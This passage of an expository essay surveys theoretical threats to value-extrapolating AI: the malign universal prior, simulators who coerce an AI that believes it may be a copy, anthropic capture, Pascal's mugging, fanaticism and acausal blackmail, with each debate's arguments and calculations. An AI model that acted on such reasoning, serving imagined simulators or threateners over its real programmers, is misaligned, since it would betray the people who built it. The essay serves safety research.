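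*Some problems with making induction benign* considers building the anthropic update into the inductor. The inductor would predict what usually comes next for inductors, anywhere in the universe, that receive this recording. The agents would then lose the advantage of knowing that someone was using the prior. But they could build their own inductors and feed them the same recording followed by a false answer. They could even use real planets as "zoos", where they would keep people like Maria and influence what those people wrote with tiny machines. If most inductors that received the recording were in zoos, the prediction would again be the agents' answer.

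To prevent this, the inductor could give more weight to inductors whose decisions affect more of the universe, but someone would then have to say which parts of the universe matter. If the measure overrated some worthless region of space, the agents could give their zoos access to it. The post is pessimistic about getting the measure right before the inductor can make any predictions. This requirement is especially awkward for value extrapolation, because the designers would have to judge what is valuable before they could predict what Maria would value.

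Commenters on the post discussed a more cautious approach, in which the designers would let programs refer to the AI's own source code with only a small complexity penalty. This would make it easier for an honest program to locate the sensor. The AI would then discount any period for which its remaining hypotheses made different predictions about a person's behavior, and infer the person's goals only from the rest. This might work for learning Maria's everyday aims. But the honest and malign programs make the same predictions about everything except her answer, so the AI could not learn in advance what the designers asked it to predict.

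Xu also suggests choosing the universal machine at random or based on very precise historical data. Agents who couldn't predict which machine the designers would use couldn't tailor their efforts to it, so they would lose most of the benefit of the anthropic update. This works only if precise history is hard to simulate and agents in different universes can't coordinate.

### What carries over to trained networks

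A neural network doesn't list programs and add up their weights, but its design and training still favor some hypotheses over others. Xu reports that Christiano made roughly the same argument about this implicit prior. Christiano has also proposed replacing it with a prior learned from people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a mechanism that could cause the problem but hasn't been observed. If training produced a predictor that searched very generally for explanations of its data, the search would include the explanation that someone was simulating the data, and the predictor might then forecast what the simulators would do.

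The network's design may also matter. According to *Some problems with making induction benign*, Christiano thought networks without weight sharing were probably safe from the malign prior problem. In these networks each step of the computation has its own parameters, so training would have to set a huge number of them correctly to simulate a universe. A network with weight sharing uses the same parameters in many places, much as the Game of Life applies one rule to every cell, and a large enough one could run the Game of Life. Language models share weights because they apply the same parameters at every position in a text.

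A more general problem arises even without scheming agents. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors that come close to an ideal mixture of hypotheses, as a network trained on varied data might. Let η be the amount by which a predictor's expected loss, in bits, exceeds the ideal mixture's. The extra prediction error is at most of order η when averaged over environments weighted by the prior, but it can reach order η/w in a single environment with prior weight w. Under the universal prior, w is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so the possible error doubles with each additional bit of K.

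Their proof takes an ideal predictor and corrupts its predictions only after a rare event, so its average performance barely changes. Suppose a recording has a one-in-a-million probability, and we replace the 10,000 predictions after it with coin flips. This raises the expected loss by at most 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.01 bits, which almost any test of average performance would miss. But if the recording does occur, all 10,000 predictions are worthless. A recording that ends with Maria entering a sealed room would be rare in ordinary training data.

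Li and Teng show that designers can reduce this risk by training on more examples of the rare cases that matter. If they raised the weight of sealed-room recordings from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the predictor came equally close to the ideal, the largest possible extra error would fall by a factor of about a thousand. Designers could collect such recordings by asking many people to reflect for a week or even a year, but not for a thousand years.

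## An AI that may be one of many simulated copies

The malign prior argument depends on program lengths that nobody can measure. A related attack requires only that an AI believe many copies of it exist. Designers might tell an AI to serve "the programmers who cause my inputs". When Maria, one of those programmers, types an instruction, the AI tries to work out what she really wants, so its behavior depends on who it thinks is typing. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, by Yudkowsky and others, describes how someone far away could exploit this.

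### How the attack works

A superintelligence elsewhere in the universe could run a million copies of the AI and give each of them the same experiences as the original. The superintelligence would produce the keystrokes the copies receive, so it could decide what sort of programmer appears to be typing. The original can't tell whether it is one of the copies. If it concludes that it probably is, it will also conclude that its programmers are probably inventions who want whatever the superintelligence has made them want.

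The attack is acausal because the superintelligence never interacts with the original AI. The harm comes from the original's own reasoning about what a distant superintelligence would do. The superintelligence has a motive to run the copies if it uses UDT or another logical decision theory, because it then treats its choice as also determining what the original predicts it will do. Running the copies might take very few resources compared with everything the superintelligence would gain control of through the original AI. Making the original expect copies and then not running them would take even fewer.

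Arbital expects the attack to work by default if three conditions hold:

- The AI reasons about the causes of its sense data, treating itself as part of the world.
- It expects distant superintelligences to use logical decision theories and to care about what happens in our part of the universe.
- A change in its beliefs about its environment can change what its goal tells it to do.

Designers could weaken the third condition by adding a check that depends only on the AI's inputs. If the AI stops whenever a certain signal arrives, it doesn't need to determine who sent it, and people can always send it. But designers couldn't define all of value extrapolation this way, because the AI has to extrapolate the values of Maria herself, and its inputs contain only what she types.

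The second condition would fail if the AI never thought about distant superintelligences. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends that early systems avoid the subject, since no known task requires a limited AI to think about it. It acknowledges that a capable AI would naturally come to it, for example when asking why we have seen no aliens. One commenter thought it futile to keep sophisticated AI systems from considering scenarios that people can imagine. Extrapolation makes the ban harder to keep, because Maria might well think about aliens during a thousand years of reflection, and an AI predicting her conclusions would have to think about them too.

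### Using simulations to protect people

The idea began as a way to restrain a dangerous AI. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces it to Rolf Nelson, who posted it on the SL4 mailing list in 2007. Nelson suggested that a friendly AI could simulate a rogue one. A real rogue AI would then be unable to tell whether it was simulated, and might behave well in case it was. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this anthropic capture. *Capability control method*, an Effective Altruism Forum page, classes it as an incentive method.

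Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, it should later simulate many young AI systems that have just taken over the world, and give ten real planets to any that leave people alone on Earth. Such an AI might value each planet equally and lose one planet by sparing Earth if its world is real. If x is its probability of being in a simulation of this kind, it should spare Earth when 10x is greater than 1 − x, or when x is above about 9%.

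Nate Soares objected that an AI has no particular reason to expect its simulators to reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi answered that humanity's descendants would have at least as much reason as anyone to simulate this period. If he is right, making an AI ignore simulators has a drawback, because it would ignore the friendly ones too.

### Two ways to count copies

An AI in this position needs a rule for judging how likely it is to be a copy. Let q be the probability that someone is running N copies alongside the original. Suppose N is a million and q is 0.1%, which leaves a 99.9% chance that only the original exists.

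The self-indication assumption tells an observer to reason as if she were a random pick from all the observers who might exist. A possible world then counts for more if it contains more observers in her position. The expected number of copies is qN, or 1,000, against one original, so the probability that the AI is a copy is

qN / (qN + 1) = 1,000 / 1,001, or about 99.9%.

The self-sampling assumption tells her to reason as if she were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. The presence of many copies in a world doesn't make that world more likely. The AI keeps the 0.1% and only then asks which observer it would be, so the probability is

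q × N / (N + 1), or just under 0.1%.

These rules also give the two answers about the sleeping woman and the coin. The probability of tails is 10/11 under self-indication and one half under self-sampling.

No observation can settle which rule is right, because the copies see everything the original sees. A record of many trials would not settle it either. If someone ran the set-up 1,000 times, about one run would contain copies, but about 99.9% of all the AIs across the runs would be copies. People who accept both figures can still disagree about whether the AI should count runs or AIs.

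Self-sampling also requires a choice of which observers to include. The 0.1% figure comes from including only those with the AI's exact experiences. Suppose we add eight billion people who exist whether or not there are copies. A random observer would then have about one chance in eight billion of being in the AI's position if there are no copies, and about one in 8,000 if there are. Being in that position would therefore give the AI strong evidence that copies exist, and the probability that it is a copy would again be about 99.9%.

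An AI can also affect how many copies of it exist. Christiano (2016), in *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, imagines an AI that manages someone's computer by predicting what the user would do and doing the same. It receives a message asking it to run a program that makes N copies of it in its current state. In the copies' world, the user is replaced by a program that always agrees to the request. The message adds that someone may already have launched such an attack. A real user would delete the message, but the AI imitates whoever its user is, so it should agree with a probability equal to its probability of being a copy.

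With a million copies and a 0.1% chance of an existing attack, self-sampling, the cautious rule, gives almost no protection, even though it seems to make agreement very unlikely. If the AI has a 0.1% chance of agreeing, the chance that copies exist rises to about 0.2%. That raises its chance of agreeing to 0.2%, which raises the chance of copies again. The two figures become consistent only when the AI is about 99.9% likely to agree, compared with about 99.9999% under self-indication.

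### Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether the belief is an error

Christiano (2015), commenting on Arbital's article in *We can imagine two regimes*, distinguished a weak form of the problem from a strong one. In the weak form, the AI's beliefs about simulations cause a few errors, and people correct each one, which limits the total damage. He still considered this a hard constraint on designers, because every prediction system might make the same error at once and continue until a person intervened.

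In the strong regime, the AI is perhaps 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and might make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano called this dire but classed it as a failure of learning, because the AI should have learned to stop predicting a simulator's interference after being wrong about it a hundred times.

Yudkowsky questioned whether the belief was an error. If the attack works only on an AI that correctly predicts millions of simulations, he would expect distant superintelligences to run them, since simulating an early AI takes very little compute. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then be useless, because a superintelligence could make the belief true.

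Christiano thought that calling such beliefs true or false took too much philosophy for granted. He saw the failure of learning as treating all observers with the same experiences as equally likely. He contrasted this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the universal prior and so competes with every predictor, including those that reject the simulation argument.

The difference matters most after a correction. Suppose a program that correctly predicts the real world has one part in 100,000 of a Bayesian predictor's total weight, and simulations have the rest. Each time the predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 50% or less and then sees that answer, the program's share at least doubles. The share can double only 16 times without exceeding 100%, so the predictor makes at most 16 such mistakes. An AI that counts observers has no such limit, because someone could make a million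 new copies after every correction, each with the memory of that correction, and the AI would again be nearly certain that it was a copy.

Yudkowsky may be right that most of the AIs holding this belief would be correct. But the designers need the original to behave well, and a belief that is true of nearly every copy can still make the original behave badly. The limit of 16 mistakes also doesn't help much if the first one is irreversible.

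Christiano suggested several defenses. Designers could run many copies during training and later delete all but those on one "real" computer, so that the AI learned to predict what happens there. An attacker might respond by simulating the whole training process, including that computer. As another defense, a second AI could alert the user whenever it saw more than a one-in-a-million chance that the user would judge an action a critical failure. It could raise the alarm even if it were nearly sure it was in a simulation, as long as it assigned a small probability to being in the real world.

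Christiano had more hope for an AI that understands that copies of it may exist but doesn't act differently as a result. Designers would need some insight into its reasoning to build one. He did not expect the problem to be central to controlling AI, partly because weaker systems should show signs of it long before it could cause a catastrophe.

### Matolcsi's simpler argument

In a second post on the malign prior that year, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) claims that program lengths are not essential to Christiano's argument. He imagines people deciding whether to fight their alien neighbors or give up territory. They ask an oracle how likely humanity's president is to approve of each choice ten years later.

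By ordinary reasoning, people would win the war and the president would approve. But the oracle notices that decisions this important are rare in the real world and easy to simulate, so it concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It judges that the simulators probably share the aliens' values, which are more common among civilizations than human values. Such simulators would want real oracles to favor the aliens, so they would simulate a president who approves after a surrender and disapproves after a war. The oracle therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrender, and the people surrender.

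The oracle answered honestly, and Matolcsi thinks it may be right that it is probably in a simulation. He mainly blames the people for asking about probabilities when they cared about expected value. Suppose the oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, but the decision matters a billion times as much if the world is real. The real case then has a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000,000, or a million, compared with about one for the simulated case, so an adviser that used these weights would recommend war.

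The people and the oracle may also disagree about the odds of being simulated. A simulation could save computation by containing only the oracle and its inputs. A farmer on the surrendered land could object that nobody would simulate his whole life just to fool an oracle. This is a good argument from his perspective, but the oracle receives only his words and can't tell whether they come from a farmer.

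In an infinite universe, there may be infinitely many oracles inside simulations and infinitely many outside, so counting them no longer works. One alternative is to give more weight to oracles in places with short descriptions, which is how Matolcsi understands the universal prior. The simulators might then need to run only one copy, in a place that is easy to describe. He considers his argument otherwise the same as the argument that the universal prior is malign. His version doesn't need some of that argument's most disputed steps, such as the claim that intelligent life could arise in a very short program, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours.

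Wyeth at first rejected both versions of the argument as too informal. He accepted that Matolcsi had generalized the argument correctly, and thought the new version showed how little the original had depended on reliable calculations. He describes his later change of mind about the malign prior in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*.

Another reader argued that people can't know what simulators want, so the possibilities cancel out. Matolcsi replied that nearly all simulators would like people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value and then serves them. A critic doubted that any amount of computing power could reveal those values. Matolcsi agreed that this part was speculative, but thought a superintelligence would learn at least something about those values, which was enough for his argument.

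Another reply was that calculating expected values also requires a prior over possible worlds, and that choosing that prior may be partly like choosing values. Matolcsi thought there might be an objective answer. He also agreed that training is unlikely to produce the kind of oracle he described, and that his argument probably matters little in practice for now.

### Whose wishes the AI would extrapolate

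Matolcsi's remedy is harder to apply to an AI that doesn't yet know its values. To give the real world more weight than a simulation, the AI needs some idea of what matters and how much. It is supposed to learn this from Maria, but how it interprets her words depends on whether it thinks she is real.

If the AI is 99.9% sure that it is a copy, "the programmers who cause my inputs" could mean different people. It could mean the simulators, who ultimately cause the inputs, in which case the AI extrapolates their wishes. It could also mean the person who seems to be typing, a simulated Maria whose character the simulators chose. They could make her agree with the real Maria in every interview but reach a different conclusion about livestock farms in year 600. The original AI, which the real Maria built, would then impose that conclusion on the real world.

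The designers could instead specify the original programmers, outside any simulation. This would work fairly well against exact copying, because a copy would remember the conversations the original had with the real Maria. But the simulators could also invent programmers who never existed, as long as the original AI could not rule out being one of the AIs that served them.

An AI that compromised by weighting each candidate's wishes by the probability that she was its programmer would give the real Maria about 0.1% of the influence, and simulators could reduce her share by running more copies. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) met a similar problem with a fallback for designers who can't implement CEV, in which an AI follows the instructions that alien AIs would give it. He thought this approach might need a filter to recognize AIs that had arisen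 independently, since otherwise the aliens would have a reason to make more copies of themselves.

Designers could also define the AI's goal by the output of a program, much as Christiano did in 2012, so that believing in simulators would not change what the goal referred to. Christiano warns that this defense is incomplete if the program takes too much computation to run often, because the AI would then need to understand the code well enough to rule out tampering by a simulator. A program that reflected for a thousand years would almost certainly take that much computation, so the AI's beliefs about simulators could still affect its estimate of what Maria would want.

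## Pascal's mugging during value extrapolation

Matolcsi's remedy for the simulated oracle was to weight each possibility by how much depends on it. The same weighting can lead an AI to disregard almost everything it believes if it can think of a large enough stake. This problem is known as Pascal's mugging: a tiny probability of an enormous stake dominates an expected-value calculation.

### The mugger's offer

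Yudkowsky introduced the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even 3^^^3, with one caret fewer, is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but multiplying 3^^^^3 by any probability that an AI would ordinarily give his story still produces an enormous number.

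*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a reward. A mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance of getting them at one in 10 quadrillion, so the offer is worth 100 happy days on average, and he hands over the wallet. The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a policy of refusing all blackmail would defeat Yudkowsky's mugger but not Bostrom's.

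The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it, not on magic. Suppose an AI assigns a 1 in 10^30 chance to a project saving 10^40 future lives. The expected number of lives saved is 10^10, or ten billion, more than the number of people alive today. An AI that maximized expected lives would let everyone on Earth die if the project required it.

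Yudkowsky thinks numbers of this size are too small to show the real difficulty. Under the universal prior, a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe has a probability of about 1 in 10^30. If the story about the project took 133 bits or more, the expected number of lives saved would fall below one. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he considers a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10^100. The mugger's story would have to take more than 10^100 bits to describe for its improbability to cancel that number, but it can be stated in one sentence.

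### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) shows that the problem extends beyond any one offer. The paper considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its data. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if that function is bounded, meaning that the utility of every outcome lies between two fixed limits.

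An expected utility is the sum, over all hypotheses, of each hypothesis's probability multiplied by its stake. In this simplified example, each extra bit halves the probability and squares the stake.

| Bits | Probability | Stake | Probability × stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 256 | 32 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 1/32 | about 4.3 billion | about 134 million |

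The later terms matter more than the earlier ones, so the sum never settles.

The proof shows that something similar happens with any unbounded utility function that a program can compute. If all programs are numbered, B(n) can be defined as the largest output among those up to number n that finish. No computable function f can stay above B for every n, because a program could look up its own number p and output f(p), which would make B(p) at least f(p). So B exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of n.

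For each of these record outputs, some hypothesis fits all the agent's data and then predicts an outcome with a stake at least as large as the record. De Blanc assumes that the probabilities of hypotheses shrink no faster than some computable function, which is true of the universal prior. The stakes therefore outgrow the probabilities, so infinitely many terms have a size of 1 or more and the sum can't converge.

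*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts over time. If the agent's utility is unbounded both above and below, no policy has a defined expected utility, so the agent can't use expected utility to compare paying the mugger with refusing him.

This second theorem assumes that the agent cares only about its own perceptions. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about one's perceptions of one's family but not about the family itself. An AI that served Maria would care about Maria herself, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. Whether its expected utilities converged would depend on the details of its utility function.

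### Averaging over candidate values

Value extrapolation adds a form of the problem in which the world contains nothing unusual. Suppose an AI is almost certain that Maria would come to care about people and animals. It gives a credence of 1 in 100,000 to a second candidate, on which she would decide that bacteria matter too. If a trillion times as much is at stake on the second candidate, its contribution to the average is

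10^12 × 1/100,000 = 10^7,

or ten million times that of the candidate the AI is almost certain of. The AI would run the world for the bacteria.

In the original mugging, an AI could look for evidence about the mugger's powers. Here it may know exactly how many bacteria there are. It is unsure only of what Maria would conclude, which nobody will observe.

Lowering the credence would not solve the problem if a candidate's values were unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, consider someone who is unsure which theory of value is right. They assume that each theory ranks gambles by expected utility and that the person does too. They also assume that she prefers one option to another whenever at least one theory does and none disagrees. A theorem of Harsanyi's then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions,

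u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every weight is positive. Unless the theories happen to cancel out, one unbounded function makes the whole sum unbounded, however small its weight.

The theorem does not provide the weights, and there is no agreed way to choose them. Suppose the AI gives 60% to a candidate that favors closing the farms and 40% to one that favors keeping them open. Each scores its preferred option at 10 and the other at 0, so closing the farms wins by 6 to 4. Multiplying the second candidate's scores by 100 doesn't change how it ranks any option or gamble, so it still describes the same preferences. But keeping the farms open now wins by 400 to 6.

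The claim that a trillion times as much is at stake for bacteria therefore has no clear meaning until someone sets an exchange rate between the two candidate sets of values. The rate can't be inferred from the choices Maria would make if she held just one of them, because those choices would be the same at any rate. She might have an opinion about the rate after ideal reflection, but the AI would have to estimate that too, and might be unsure between rates that differ by a factor of a trillion.

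### Four remedies

De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution. If an AI counted at most 10^20 lives, a 1 in 10^30 chance of saving any larger number would be worth no more than a ten-billionth of a life. However, the AI would assign almost the same utility to all outcomes near the limit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives someone 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second coin toss gives 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the limit, the AI will choose the first toss to avoid the extra second.

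A limit on the total value of the world also makes the value of helping people depend on distant events. If other galaxies already contained enough happy people, ending extreme poverty on Earth would add little value. The AI might even choose to help a few people in the unlikely case that history had been terrible, rather than everyone in the likely case that it had been good, because a good history would already have brought the total close to the limit.

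Yudkowsky's 2013 post explores a different remedy, a leverage penalty based on a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson. Few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so the AI divides the probability of being in that position by roughly N. Naming a larger number then doesn't make the mugger's offer more attractive.

Yudkowsky objects that the penalty can make an AI ignore overwhelming evidence. Even if the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, the AI can't believe that he will save a googolplex of people, because no amount of evidence that a human could take in would overcome odds that long. The AI would also have to reject a well-confirmed theory of physics if the theory implied that our descendants could create that many people.

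The penalty is less of a problem at ordinary cosmic scales, where evidence can overcome it. Yudkowsky estimated a prior probability of around 10^-68 that people on Earth will decide the fate of 10^80 centuries of life. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome that, and human eyes take in around a million bits a second. He still called the problem wide open, and his best proposal was to combine this penalty with one for complexity.

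The penalty does not cover the bacteria candidate, whose stakes depend on both the number of bacteria and how much Maria would value each one. Penalizing candidates for the size of their stakes instead would make it hard for the AI to learn that people would come to see something as enormously important. Moral discoveries of that kind are one of the main reasons to extrapolate values.

A third remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended in 1714. The simplest version fails because almost any outcome can be divided into unlikely ones. For example, a 50% chance of ten happy years covers a vast number of slightly different decades, each with a probability below the cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by having the agent ignore the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. However, with a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, the agent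 would rank 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the cut-off no higher than one good life with a probability just above it.

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) argues that there may be a principled reason for a cut-off, because very small probabilities violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory. It also says that the exact level would still be somewhat arbitrary. This is awkward for extrapolation because the AI's credences are rough guesses. If the cut-off were 1 in 100,000 and the AI's credence in the bacteria candidate rose from 0.9 in 100,000 to 1.1 in 100,000, the AI could go from ignoring bacteria to caring about little else.

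The last remedy, normalising, puts every candidate on the same scale, for example by scoring its best available option 1 and its worst 0. The bacteria candidate could then contribute no more than its credence of 1 in 100,000. But at equal credence, a candidate on which the decision hardly matters would get as much weight as one on which the wrong choice is catastrophic. A candidate with unbounded stakes might also have no best or worst option with which to set the scale.

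Normalising also lets irrelevant options affect the choice. In the farm example, closing the farms scores 0.6 and keeping them open scores 0.4. Suppose the AI notices that it could also build ten times as many farms. This option is worth −90 on the first candidate's original scale and 0 on the second's. Normalising again gives the following scores.

| Option | First candidate (60%) | Second candidate (40%) | Average |
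|---|---|---|---|
| Close the farms | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Keep them open | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Build ten times as many | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI now keeps the farms open, because of an option that neither candidate would choose.

### The debate over fanaticism

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI that paid the mugger would be making a mistake. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defends the view that any certain good is worse than a tiny chance of some much larger good. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also states the view for harms, so that any bad outcome is less bad than a tiny chance of some disaster.

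Beckstead and Thomas show why the view is hard to avoid. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for one that gives a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 swaps, she has less than one chance in 10^21 of living through the night.

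She must refuse a swap that looks excellent, accept a ticket that is almost certainly worthless, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Each of the four remedies, if it works, leads her to refuse one of the swaps.

Wilkinson thinks our intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to a strange inconsistency. Suppose an AI prefers a safe option to a long shot, and is unsure how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilization, which neither option can affect. For some kinds of uncertainty, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to bring the total value of history above any given level, and more likely for some levels. The AI should then prefer the long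 shot, even though it knows it would return to the safe option whatever archaeologists discovered. It can avoid this inconsistency only by letting the facts about the Indus Valley change its ranking directly, which seems worse.

But accepting fanaticism leads to a similar inconsistency. The St Petersburg gamble yields 2 with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, but every possible payoff is finite. Beckstead and Thomas consider two independent gambles like this. Before the draw, a fanatical agent has no reason to prefer either one. Once it learns the second gamble's result, however, it would rather have the first, whatever that result is. They also argue that such an agent would prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to every finite good. A civilization that reasoned this way might put nearly all its resources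 into researching infinite payoffs and never build a utopia, even though it could.

### Leaving the choice to the extrapolated people

People have not settled this debate, so designers might want Maria and everyone else to settle it during their reflection. The AI would then have to act before it knew their answer. If it used unbounded expected value in the meantime, it might never adopt the remedy they chose.

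Suppose the AI is 99% sure that people would want it to refuse the mugger, and gives the other 1% to a candidate extrapolation that counts 10^40 lives in full. If the mugger's claim has a 1 in 10^30 chance of being true, that candidate still contributes 0.01 × 10^10, or 100 million expected lives, so the AI pays. Better evidence about people's wishes could reduce the 1% but would probably never eliminate it.

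The AI could instead follow whichever candidate it considers most likely, a rule that Beckstead and Thomas mention as a way to avoid the problem. But if it gave one candidate a credence of 40% and two others 30% each, it would follow the first even where the other two agreed on a different action.

Christiano's ratings of actions suggest a better temporary rule, provided that the ratings have a limit. If the AI is 99% sure that Maria would rate refusing at 10 and paying at 0, and 1% sure of the reverse, refusing scores 9.9 and paying scores 0.1. If it later becomes 90% sure that she would want it to pay, it pays. With limited ratings, Maria can still reach a fanatical conclusion, but the AI won't act on it while it thinks she is very unlikely to reach it.

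A limited rating scale also can't show how bad a mistake might be. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that Maria would rate some action at 6 and waiting at 5. It sees a 1% chance that she would consider the action a catastrophe and rate it at 0, with waiting at 10. The action has an expected rating of 5.94, against 5.05 for waiting, so the AI would choose it even if the catastrophe would be permanent. The designers would therefore need a separate rule against irreversible actions and would have to decide how small a risk the AI could ignore when applying it.

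An AI that avoided irreversible actions could also wait too long. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a utility function under which an agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better by taking it one step later, so no policy is optimal. An AI that always expected another year of reflection to improve its estimate of Maria's wishes could be in the same position, unless waiting had a downside. The designers could give it a deadline, but they would have to choose the date before anyone knew what Maria would say about it.

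## Blackmail by an agent the AI only predicts

An agent might be able to threaten an AI acausally if each could predict the other, even if the agent is in a distant galaxy or does not exist yet. Yudkowsky's mugger, by contrast, had to find his victim and say what he wanted. Suppose the AI works out that a distant agent will do something horrible unless the AI gives up some resources, and the agent works out whether an AI like this would give in. The threat is profitable if the AI would give in, but otherwise carrying it out takes effort and gains nothing.

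*Roko's basilisk*, a reference page on the best-known version of the idea, describes two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice knows this before Bob exists because she has read his program. If she is certain that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to leave the money. But Bob can't make this threat if he follows causal decision theory. By the time he acts, Alice has already decided, so punishing her would achieve nothing, and she can see from his program that he won't do it.

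### Roko's post

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko applied this reasoning to CEV. An AI that acted on humanity's extrapolated wishes could do more good the earlier it existed, so Roko suggested that it might commit itself to punishing people who had known about the risk of human extinction but had not given all their spare income to reducing it. People who foresaw the punishment would give more. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Some later accounts mistook the post for an advertisement for Yudkowsky's program.

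Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. He later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that someone might find a variant that worked. The ban made the post famous and led outsiders to think LessWrong's users believed the argument, though most had rejected it.

The simplest objection is that punishing people for past decisions uses resources and can't change those decisions. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among decision theorists, the AI would have no reason to do it. Theories such as UDT can favor carrying out such a threat, but the argument fails for other reasons too. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it then didn't carry it out. To be sure it wasn't bluffing, people would have to understand its reasoning in great detail, and Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth knew enough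 to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. He also thought it obvious that an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes would not torture people, since torture goes against common human values.

These objections are convincing when the victims are people but weaker when the victim is an AI, because two very capable AIs might understand each other much better than people could understand either of them. An AI that extrapolated human values could then be the victim of blackmail rather than the blackmailer.

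### A threat in numbers

Suppose a threatener demands something worth 5 to the AI and will otherwise inflict a harm of 10. The threatener predicts the AI perfectly and threatens only agents that would give in.

The result depends on whether the threatener can see what the AI does. In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), the threatener is a researcher who has read an AI's source code and can predict its behavior. The researcher has a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once released, the virus will stop only if the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher dislikes risk and releases the virus only if the AI is almost certain to pay.

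Causal and evidential agents that find the virus both pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An updateless agent compares whole policies and refuses to pay, because an agent known to refuse would never face the virus.

A distant threatener can't see any payment, so it has to rely on its prediction of whether the agent will pay. A causal agent now refuses, because nothing it does can affect the threatener. An evidential agent's choice depends on how much it has worked out. If it doesn't yet know whether there is a threat, refusing is better news, because the threatener leaves refusers alone. Paying becomes better news once the agent has concluded that there is a threat, because it suggests a loss of 5 instead of 10.

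| Agent | Threatener sees the payment | Threatener only predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pays and loses 5 | Refuses and loses nothing |
| Evidential | Pays and loses 5 | Pays and loses 5 if it has concluded that there is a threat |
| Updateless | Refuses and loses nothing | Refuses and loses nothing |

An evidential agent can lose money even to someone who threatens no harm. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, then sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if the house is sound and the owner will pay, or if it has termites and the owner won't. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays because paying means the house is sound, even though paying doesn't change whether the house has termites. If 1% of houses have them, an agent that pays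 loses $10,990 on average and an agent that refuses loses $10,000.

A causal agent that foresaw the virus would want to commit to refusing, but it would see no point in committing against a researcher who already had its original code.

### When refusing is the wrong policy

An updateless agent does well in these examples because the threatener leaves refusers alone. Some threateners might not. They might have committed themselves to a threat before considering whom they would face, or they might want to do harm anyway. Let q be the share of distant agents that threaten everyone and strike anyone who refuses. Let s be the share that threaten only agents who would pay. The rest make no threats. The expected costs are

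refusing: 10q

paying: 5(q + s)

Refusing is better only when 10q < 5q + 5s, which simplifies to q < s. If q is 10% and s is 30%, refusing costs 1 and paying costs 2. If q is 30% and s is 10%, refusing costs 3 and paying still costs 2.

A larger harm favors paying. If the threatener inflicted 50 instead of 10, refusing would be better only when s was more than nine times q. Unless the AI limited how much harm it counted, a threatener could make paying look best for almost any q above zero, as in Pascal's mugging.

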